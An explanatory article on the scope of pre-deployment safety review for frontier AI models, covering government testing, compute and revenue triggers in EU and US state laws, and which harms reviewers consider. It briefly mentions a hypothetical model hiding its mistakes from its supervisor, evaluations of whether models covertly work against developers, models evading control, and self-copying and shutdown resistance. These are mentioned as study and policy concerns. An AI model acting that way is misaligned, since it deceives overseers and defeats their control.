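# The scope of pre-deployment safety review for AI models, and whether it expands beyond its purpose

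## What pre-deployment review is and what its scope consists of

Pre-deployment review is the examination of an AI model for specified risks before its developer releases it or puts it to use. The reviewer may be the developer, an outside evaluator or a government body. Most reviews concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The usual worry is that such a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, tests models for the government, and companies work with it voluntarily.

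Much of the argument about pre-deployment review is over its scope, which consists of the models it covers, the harms the reviewer may consider (the reviewer's remit), the stage at which it applies, the depth of its demands, and its power over release. A review with too narrow a remit misses new dangers, while one whose remit can grow freely may end up serving unintended purposes, such as shielding the reviewer from blame or giving officials leverage over companies they dislike. The most discussed precedent is the institutional review board (IRB), the committee that must approve most research on human subjects at American institutions before it begins. IRBs exist to protect people from harmful experiments, but critics say they have expanded to cover research and concerns far from that purpose, and some of these critics expect the same of AI review.

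### What happens in a review

In late 2024, the American and British governments jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model. Newer models have long since surpassed o1, but the testers published enough to show each step. The American testers work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, OpenAI gave the two countries' AI safety institutes access for a limited period before releasing the model on 5 December. The institutes' own engineers and scientists ran the tests. The National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the Americans with the cyber tests, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped them with the biology tests.

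The evaluators tested o1's skill in hacking, in biology, and in writing software and improving other AI models. Some tests were questions with known answers. In others, the model worked as an agent, using software tools to work through a task step by step until it finished or ran out of steps. Experts also watched it work and probed what it could do.

The results were all comparisons with earlier models. On 40 public hacking challenges, the American institute found that o1 solved 45%, against 35% for the best older model. The British institute used a different set of tasks, and o1 solved 36% of those at "apprentice" level, against 46% for the best older model. The two institutes were testing for the same kind of danger but disagreed on whether o1 was ahead of its predecessors. Part of this may be noise, since small differences fell within the margin of error. The version they tested was also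 bad at calling software tools, and the testers had to add prompts and error recovery to get it through the tasks. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe the methods in a full technical report.

OpenAI received the findings before it released the model. The public got a summary on 18 December, thirteen days after release, with a warning that the findings were preliminary. The summary omitted the British institute's biology results, which the institute withheld. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its system card, the report a developer issues on a model's risks, but did not include their results. OpenAI could choose whether to act on the findings, and NIST's summary lists no changes the company made in response.

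Testers now tend to get more access than they did with o1. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. This lets testers see what a model could do for someone who got around its refusals. Otherwise, a model that refuses to write an attack program would look harmless even if it could write one.

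The models have also become much harder to test. In December 2026 the British institute, now the AI Security Institute, published the results of its hardest cyberattack exercise, a simulated company network without human defenders. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, the exercise took five months to design, build and secure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in just over five hours. The institute called the result a floor for what the model can do, which leaves reviewers with little idea of how much more it can do.

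### Evaluation, audit, review and licensing

People use these four words loosely, and a good many disputes about AI review come from mixing them up.

An evaluation measures what a model does under set conditions. The 45% on hacking challenges is one such result, and by itself it doesn't show whether o1 was safe to release. A review also needs someone to choose which risks to examine, order the evaluations and judge what the results mean for release.

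An audit checks a developer's conduct against a standard, which may be a law or the developer's own promises. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact between the Trump administration and six technology companies, relies on audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported in December 2026 that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance by 31 January 2027. Because an audit judges conduct, a company could meet a poor standard and still build a dangerous model, or fail through carelessness with a harmless one.

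In practice the same people often review both the model and the company's controls. In November 2026 OpenAI named four private evaluators that would work inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

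Licensing, which some writers call preclearance or approval regulation, forbids a developer to release a model without government permission. Under review alone, a developer may release a model even after a bad result. De facto licensing falls somewhere between the two, because the law makes the system voluntary but in practice no developer can release a model without the government's assent.

Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that reviewing a model is not meaningful oversight if the review has no consequences. This seems mostly right as a description of the o1 test, but it leaves out that a company may fix a fault once someone points it out. The government presents its agreements partly as a way to get such voluntary improvements, though it is hard to tell from outside how often companies make them.

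### The five dimensions of scope

Suppose a fictional developer, Alder, trains a model called Heron from January to March. Alder's own engineers start using it in April, and Alder plans to release it to the public in June.

Whether Heron is reviewed depends on the trigger, the criterion that makes a model subject to review. If the trigger is the amount of computing used in training, Alder knows in January, before Heron exists, whether the model will need review. If it is a measured capability, such as skill at breaking into computers, someone has to test Heron in a small review to find out whether it needs a larger one. A rule based on the developer's revenue would exempt Heron if Alder were a start-up, however dangerous the model. The rule must also specify whether the improved Heron that Alder releases in September counts as a new model.

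The scope of a review also includes which harms it covers. CAISI's testers would look at hacking, biology and chemistry. They would have no reason to check whether Heron leaks customers' personal data or tells anxious users that they are right about everything. But suppose that during a hacking test, one of them notices Heron hiding its mistakes from the person supervising it. She may have to leave this out of her report if the remit is a closed list, but she can include it, along with anything else she finds troubling, if the remit is open. The official wording for CAISI is open. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* says the centre will focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and a great deal could one day depend on how "such as" is interpreted.

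The stage at which review starts matters because a model can do damage before anyone sells it. If review starts in May, before the public release, Alder's engineers will already have had Heron working on the company's systems for a month, but if it starts in January, reviewers will have very little to examine. Some reviewers are moving earlier anyway. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and is another of OpenAI's four, will assess the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards. CAISI's agreements also allow testing after release.

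Depth is how much Alder has to provide for the review. In a shallow review, the testers get two weeks with the version of Heron that customers will use. In a deep one, they get a version without safeguards, along with the training data, the source code and long conversations with the people who built it, which is roughly what OpenAI has offered its private evaluators. Testers will usually find more in a deeper review, but it takes longer and gives more people access to Alder's most valuable secrets.

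Finally, the scope of a review includes the reviewer's power over release. The testers report that Heron can break into company networks that no earlier model could. If they have no power, Alder reads the report, perhaps adds a filter, and releases Heron in June. If they can publish, Alder's customers read the report too. If they can impose a delay, they can hold Heron back until the filter works. Under licensing, Alder can't release Heron until an official approves it.

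These dimensions interact, and the reviewer's power matters most here. A very wide remit may do little harm if the reviewer can only advise, since Alder would just spend an afternoon reading a long list of complaints about Heron. If the same reviewer had a veto, every complaint would become a possible reason to keep Heron off the market, even with no change to the remit. So one can't properly judge whether the review should consider more harms without knowing what the reviewer can do about them.

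Hatheway, for instance, wants testers to look beyond national security to data privacy and the integrity of information. She would give the work to independent institutes at universities and non-profits, which would publish their results but, under her proposal, would not have a veto. This is much less alarming than having a licensing agency review the same list of harms. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the White House on AI, has warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment whoever runs it. His objection applies to the depth of testing and the power of the testers, and much less to the range of harms they cover.

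### How government testing arose

Governments began testing frontier models only a few years ago. Britain established its AI safety institute in 2023, and the American institute, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI that same year. In August 2024, the American institute signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described these agreements as the first of their kind and said the institute would give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, but the institute claimed no power to hold back a model.

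In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed the institute CAISI and complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the centre's core function stayed largely the same after the renaming. That seems fair for the testing itself, though the list of named risks had changed. It included chemical weapons but not AI development, which was one of the three subjects of the o1 test.

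The work around the testing changed more. Lutnick also asked the centre to assess foreign AI systems, look for malign foreign influence in them and track international competition in AI. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 increased the centre's assigned tasks to seventeen, and by December NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* listed measuring foreign political bias in models as an example project. This work has little to do with whether an American company's next model is safe to release, though some of it may be well worth doing.

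On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their earlier agreements, so every major American developer now took part. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST did not say how many took place before release, so the number of pre-deployment reviews may be much lower. The new agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies may take part.

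Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The Hindustan Times, citing unnamed sources, attributed the removal to White House officials, who were completing an executive order on model testing (Executive Order 14409). The same sources said that in June officials told CAISI to stop issuing public reports while the government carried out the order, though testing continued internally. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) still described publication as stopped. That slightly overstates the halt, because NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June.

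The centre took its latest name, CAISSI, in the autumn of 2026, after Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lasted four days in April, and his successor resigned after about three months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that in the autumn the White House asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices.

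When the five companies' agreements came into place in May, the centre's testing had no basis in statute. Lawmakers had drafted bills to establish the centre permanently in law, but none had passed. Contracts with the companies and directives from the Commerce Secretary determined what the centre tested and for which harms. The contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic had already changed once to fit new directives.

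## Which models are reviewed

CAISI tests the models that companies agree to hand over. Four laws define in advance which models they cover: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All four rely mainly on how much computing was used to train a model, and the three American laws also use the developer's revenue. None of them requires a developer to get government permission before releasing a model, and the American laws mostly require disclosure.

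### What the laws require of a covered model

The EU comes closest to compulsory review. According to the European Commission, developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce the systemic risks their models pose. But the developers do this themselves, and no official has to approve the result before release.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its plan for managing catastrophic risks. Before or when it releases a new model, the company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments under that plan, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The company therefore has to do some review, but it chooses the tests and decides what counts as passing. It can also wait until release to publish the summaries, which leaves outsiders no time to object beforehand.

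New York's legislature first passed a much stricter bill. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have banned a large developer from deploying a model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", though the developer would still have assessed that risk itself. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it, and complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

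The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* drops the ban, copies most of SB 53, and cuts the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026).

One rule in the final RAISE Act resembles licensing. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. But the statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the model doesn't have to pass any test. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is small for a company large enough to be covered. The rule could become more demanding, because the statement must include whatever information the office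 requires.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as going a significant step further than the other two states' laws because of this requirement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* starts the duty in 2028. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency. Because the audit is annual, a company could release a model months before any auditor looks at how it handled the risks.

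### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. It uses a lower threshold, 10^23, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. That status brings lighter duties than systemic risk does, such as having a copyright policy. California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order also used 10^26, as its threshold for reporting to the federal government, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

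Training compute is a proxy for capability, because models have generally become more capable as developers trained them with more of it. The EU also reasons, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out, that developers have to plan their compute in advance, so they should know beforehand that they will cross the threshold. Compute is also a rough proxy for a developer's wealth. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of reaching 10^25 floating-point operations at tens of millions of euros.

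Developers have exact records of their compute. A regulator could roughly check these against a cloud provider's bills or the number of chips in a data centre, but will mostly have to rely on the developer's figures.

Using training compute as a proxy for danger can both include models that pose little risk and miss models that pose a lot. A company that uses an enormous training run to produce a mediocre model has the same duties as one whose model is the best in the world at hacking. A specialised biology model may need far less compute than a chatbot and could still help someone design a pathogen. The state laws would exclude it both because of its low compute and because they cover only models designed for general use. The laws also don't count computing done after training. A model that can spend hours working through a hard problem may be much more dangerous than one that answers at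 once, even if both took the same amount of compute to train.

A developer can also stay below the compute threshold through distillation, which uses a large model's outputs to train a smaller one. The smaller model gains much of the large model's skill for a fraction of the compute. New York's 2025 bill covered a distilled copy of a frontier model if the compute used to train the copy cost more than $5 million. Neither the final act nor SB 53 has such a clause.

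### How a fixed compute figure drifts

Suppose that Alder, the fictional developer of Heron, trained its 2026 model with 2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold and well below the American one. If Alder's training compute grows fivefold a year, its 2027 model will use 10^26 operations, exactly the American threshold. Any further growth will put its models above that threshold, even if Alder has fallen behind its competitors by then and nobody considers its models frontier models any more.

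Developers learn to get more out of the same compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a rival in 2027 could match the capability of a 2026 model trained with 10^26 operations using only 3.3 × 10^25. The rival's model could do just as much harm, but it would fall below the American threshold of 10^26 operations. It would still be above the EU's threshold of 10^25. At the same rate, developers could match the 2026 model with fewer than 10^25 operations a little over two years after it was trained.

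Both growth rates are uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute behind frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth, Alder's 2027 model would use 8 × 10^25 operations, and Alder would cross the American threshold a couple of months later than at fivefold. Researchers at Epoch also estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Their range was five to fourteen months, or a reduction of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year. The rival would then need between 1.9 × 10^25 and 5.5 × 10^25 operations. That whole range is below the American threshold, so the uncertainty is mostly about how fast the threshold fails. These estimates rest on models from 2023 and earlier, and today's heavier use of reinforcement learning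 may have changed the rates.

Lawmakers would have to raise the compute threshold about fivefold each year to follow the frontier, but cut it to about a third of its value each year to keep covering every model that can do a certain kind of damage. Starting from 10^26, the two thresholds would be about 1.3 × 10^28 and 3.7 × 10^24 after three years, more than 3,000 times apart, so no single threshold can serve both purposes for long.

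California's legislators seem to have noticed this. SB 53 provides for regular advice on updating the definition of a frontier model so that it still describes models at the frontier, which suggests a higher compute threshold. But in the bill's findings, the legislators acknowledge that models behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and they leave that problem to later legislation.

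### Developer revenue

The three states impose their heavier duties only on a "large frontier developer", one that has crossed the compute threshold and, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A developer below that figure must still publish a short report when it releases a frontier model. The report covers details such as the model's supported languages and intended uses, but needn't include a risk assessment.

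Revenue is a proxy for a company's ability to pay for compliance. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Revenue is also the easiest trigger to verify, because companies already report it to tax authorities and usually to auditors.

Revenue is a poor guide to danger. A laboratory funded by investors could train the most capable model in the world without earning anything, and California would require only the short report from it. This is hard to justify on grounds of cost. If 10^25 operations cost tens of millions of euros in 2024, then 10^26 cost hundreds of millions at the same prices, and anyone who can raise that much can probably afford to write a risk assessment. Counting affiliates' revenue creates the opposite problem, because a tiny laboratory counts as large if a high-revenue company, such as a supermarket chain,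 owns it.

New York's 2025 bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, wherever the money came from. Spending seems a better proxy than revenue for who can build something dangerous, but it is harder for an outsider to check, and falling compute prices would gradually let more developers stay below the threshold.

### Measured capability

A law could cover models based on their capabilities rather than proxies, as EU law formally does. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators judge with technical tools and benchmarks. Exceeding the 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities, and the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its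 own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

The state laws have no such flexibility. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train is not a frontier model in California, even if it can hack into a bank. Capability is considered only afterwards, when a large developer sets thresholds in its own framework for when one of its frontier models could pose a catastrophic risk. Executive Order 14409 instead uses capability as the trigger, with a classified threshold for cyber skill.

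A capability trigger avoids the drift, because a more efficient model gets the same score as the less efficient one it replaces. But capability is hard to measure. If the testers of o1 hadn't repaired its tool use, they would have recorded a lower score. A capability trigger therefore lets through models that nobody tested thoroughly enough. It can also catch harmless ones, such as a model that scores well because the test questions were in its training data. Anyone with access to the model can check the result of a public test by repeating it, but outsiders can't repeat a classified test.

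A capability trigger also gives developers no advance notice of whether a model will be reviewed. This matters more for a start-up deciding whether it can afford to train a model than for OpenAI, which can assume that the law will cover everything it releases.

### Modification and fine-tuning

Rules on modified models use the size of the change as a proxy for how much the risk has changed.

The three states require a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. They leave it to large developers to explain, in their own frameworks, how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A company that releases small improvements every two weeks could have a very different model by the end of the year without making any change it considers substantial. Outsiders can check whether the company followed its own definition if that definition is precise enough.

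The state laws count compute cumulatively. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later adds 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. A developer therefore cannot avoid that classification by training a model to just below the threshold and doing the rest of the training later.

In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider (the EU's term for a developer) if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Those duties cover only the modification. The one-third figure is only an indication, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains. The legal test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company that can't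 find out the original's compute uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which for a systemic-risk model is about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations. The original developer's own updates never count as such a modification, because the Commission treats them as part of the same model's lifecycle, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out.

A threshold of one third of the original training compute is very high. According to Pinsent Masons, the EU's AI Office assumed that no modification in use at the time would make anyone the provider of a systemic-risk model. The threshold therefore exempts thousands of businesses that adapt a model to answer customers' emails, but also people who fine-tune a powerful model to stop it refusing dangerous requests. Such fine-tuning can take a tiny fraction of the original compute, so compute is an almost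 useless proxy for the risk it creates.

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. SB 53 has no separate threshold for companies that fine-tune another developer's model. It appears to cover such a company only if the company itself uses as much compute as the definition of a frontier model requires.

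### The developer's own declaration

In practice, all of these triggers depend on the developer to report that it qualifies. A developer that meets the EU's threshold has two weeks to notify the AI Office. In New York and Illinois, large developers must file disclosure statements. SB 53 applies even to a company that "intends to use" enough compute, and outsiders may not know of that intention for a while.

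A declaration is a proxy for what the developer knows, so it works well for honest, careful developers but misses those who lie or miscount. It may also draw in cautious companies that file just to be safe. As a check, New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have filed, so a journalist or competitor can see who is missing. Illinois also protects employees who report violations. Its auditors will be less useful for finding undeclared developers, because a company that hasn't declared itself a large frontier developer is unlikely to hire one.

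### One model under every trigger

Suppose Alder's compute grows fourfold, so that it trains Heron in early 2027 with 8 × 10^25 operations. It releases Heron in June and an improved version in September, after a further 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. Alder's revenue was $400 million in 2026 and is $600 million in 2027.

| Trigger | June 2027 (8 × 10^25) | September 2027 (1.1 × 10^26) | January 2028 (revenue now $600 million) |
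|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute, over 10^25 | Covered. Alder notifies the AI Office and must assess and reduce risks | Covered, as the same model | Covered |
| EU designation for capability | Not needed, since compute already covers Heron | Not needed | Not needed |
| State compute, over 10^26 | Not covered | Covered. Alder publishes a short report with no risk assessment | Covered |
| State revenue, over $500 million | Not large | Not large | Large. Alder needs a framework, files disclosure statements in New York and Illinois, and soon needs an Illinois auditor |
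| State rule on substantial modification | Does not apply | Makes no difference, since Heron is newly a frontier model | Applies to later versions. Alder's framework defines "substantial" |
| EU rule for outside modifiers, over one third | A customer needs more than 2.7 × 10^25 | A customer needs about 3.7 × 10^25 | Same as September |
| US classified cyber threshold | Depends on the test result | Depends on a new test | No change unless someone tests again |

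Although Heron does not change between September and January, Alder must start publishing summaries of its risk assessments with later releases because its annual sales were strong. None of the three state laws covers Heron in June, when the public first gets access to it.

### Who can change the triggers

The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a rule that the original law empowers it to make and that the European Parliament or the member states can block. Article 51 requires the Commission to do this when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, but it has been slow to act. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany were already pushing for a higher figure in July 2025, to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist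 Yoshua Bengio supported a revision.

In February 2026 the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The official text of 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25. The number of covered models is growing quickly because officials have left the threshold unchanged, which complicates the concern that review is expanding beyond its purpose.

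In California, changing the compute or revenue threshold takes a new statute. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates every year. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify it. SB 1047 would instead have let a new state agency set the compute threshold from 2027. An early version of SB 53 also let the attorney general adjust a definition by regulation. Legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to another committee analysis from the California State Assembly. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a plan for independent audits from 2030, which Illinois has now revived with an earlier start date.

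Illinois's emergency management agency can also only recommend changes. New York's new office may write rules to implement the RAISE Act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that serve the act's purpose. These powers don't clearly let the office lower the compute threshold, but it could require much more of developers already above the threshold without a legislative vote.

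Most of the changes legislators made to these triggers in 2025 and 2026 narrowed them. New York's rewrite is a partial exception because, although it dropped the clause on distillation, it also dropped the requirement that a frontier model's training compute cost more than $100 million. As computing gets cheaper, a developer may be able to train a model with more than 10^26 operations for less than that, and the model will still count as a frontier model in New York.

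## Which harms are reviewed

Once a law covers a model, someone has to decide which harms to review it for. Legislators can write a closed list, so that developers know in advance what to test for, or they can set an open-ended standard, such as "serious harm to the public", and leave the reviewer to work out what it includes.

Either way, the drafters must also decide how severe and how likely a harm has to be, and how much the model has to contribute to it. These details can matter more than the list. If a law covered cyberattacks of any size, Alder would have to assess whether Heron could help a teenager guess his sister's password.

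### California's closed list

SB 53 requires large developers to assess "catastrophic risk". According to the text in AGORA, this means a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing something on a short list:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
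- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up over many separate incidents. Suppose a popular health app runs on Heron, and Heron's bad advice kills a thousand people over a year, one at a time. SB 53 wouldn't require Alder to assess that risk, because no single incident kills more than 50 people and bad advice isn't on the list. The legislators seem to have intended this. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes the law as focused on catastrophe rather than on more immediate concerns such as bias, misinformation and privacy.

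An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. Legislators halved that threshold even as they narrowed the bill's triggers. The change probably matters little in practice, because a weapon that can kill more than 50 people can usually kill more than 100.

The law requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material" and sets no minimum probability. A 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people amounts to 100 expected deaths. Alder could consider that chance material while a competitor dismissed it, and both could be acting lawfully. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

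The model must "materially contribute" to the harm, so it needn't be the only cause. The law excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from somewhere other than an AI model, such as a page of a chemistry textbook that Heron recites. Harm would probably count if Heron had worked out why a novice's batch of nerve agent kept failing. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which presumably takes most military use out of the assessment.

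The list covers a cyberattack only if it happens without meaningful human oversight. If a gang used Heron to break into a hospital network and directed each step itself, the attack would seem to fall outside the list, even if many patients died. This is an odd gap, because helping people hack is one of the main things that government testers look for.

California's annual review of the law's definitions won't necessarily fix this, because it doesn't have to cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

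### The EU's open standard

Under the EU AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights "or the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model.

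The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to society as a whole, which could describe almost any social problem. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions models that copy themselves, but also harmful bias, disinformation and damage to privacy. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss. Article 3 defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so a rare disaster and a common but milder harm could both qualify.

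Most of the narrowing comes from the requirement that the risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities. If a less advanced model could cause the same harm, a developer can argue that the risk isn't systemic.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers following the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They are also expected to identify other risks.

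The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code sets out the procedure for identifying further risks. Alder would first list the risks that Heron might pose to any of the interests in the Act's definition. The Code's examples include major accidents, the concentration of power, and risks to privacy, the environment, "non-human welfare" and economic security. Alder must consider past incidents, what it knows about similar models, and relevant information from the EU's AI Office. It then analyses each risk's nature and sources, and decides which risks are systemic.

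Suppose Alder's first list of harms includes translators losing their jobs and hackers shutting down a power grid. Alder drops the job losses because much weaker models also translate well. It keeps the power grid attack because only the best models can plan one. Alder then writes scenarios for how the attack might happen, tests Heron, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It could express these estimates in numbers or in words, such as "unlikely" for the probability and "high" for the severity.

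A developer that follows the Code may release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. For the four specified risks, it must judge this using measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The duties are looser for risks that the developer has identified itself, which are the hardest to define. For these, it can use other criteria if capability levels aren't suitable.

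The developer also has an incentive to keep its list short. The AI Office can send it information about a new danger, but the developer still decides first whether that danger is systemic. The experts who chaired the drafting were more worried about the law reaching too far. They urged the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

### How companies set their own remit

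Developers had their own lists of harms before these laws took effect. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which governs how the company handles the most serious risks from its models, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 500 people would be nearly ten times California's threshold but still below OpenAI's. OpenAI has other safeguards for lesser harms.

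OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to the harm, the harm must be severe, and the company must be able to measure the capability. The harm must also be new, meaning people couldn't have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

In the 2025 version, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" threshold, which requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" threshold, which requires them during development as well. OpenAI studies five more areas, including a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, as "research categories" without such thresholds.

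It makes sense for a testing programme to cover only dangers it can measure, but a danger can be serious even if nobody can measure it. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons into its research categories partly because it can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A government tester with the right clearances might be able to, so the dangers a review should cover depend partly on who conducts it.

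An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, had a similarly short list. It set capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research. It kept cyber operations under investigation but set no threshold for them.

OpenAI's most disputed change to its list came in April 2025, when it removed persuasion, which its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* had tracked since 2023. OpenAI argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and that the risks don't fit its criteria for severe harm. It said it would deal with them through its rules against political manipulation and its investigations of influence operations. OpenAI didn't specify which criterion persuasion fails. The most likely is the last one, since voters who have been persuaded can change their minds again, though doing so after an election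 wouldn't change the result.

Safety experts disagreed about the revised framework as a whole, according to Fortune (2025). Some praised its clearer risk categories, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, voiced concerns.

About thirteen months later, in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) brought persuasion back in a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU's Code. The new framework covers the Code's four specified risks: cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation, so it hasn't necessarily changed its mind about persuasion, but a company that wants to follow the Code has to assess manipulation.

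### Why one model attracts so many concerns

Suppose a school uses an AI model called Heron to mark essays, a clinic uses it to summarise patients' notes, and a bank uses it to write to loan applicants. Heron gives lower marks to pupils who write in dialect. One could blame the school for letting a machine mark essays without checking the results, or one could say that Heron is biased. Both are true, but describing the problem as bias in Heron makes it a matter for the model's reviewers rather than a matter of how the school marks essays.

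People can do this with almost any social concern. The Code lists "discriminatory bias", "lack of performance reliability" and "lawlessness" among the model tendencies that are possible sources of systemic risk. The clinic's mistaken summaries would count as unreliability, and an illegal letter from the bank would count as lawlessness. This is much less of a problem with a model that only reads X-rays, because it can only go wrong by misreading them.

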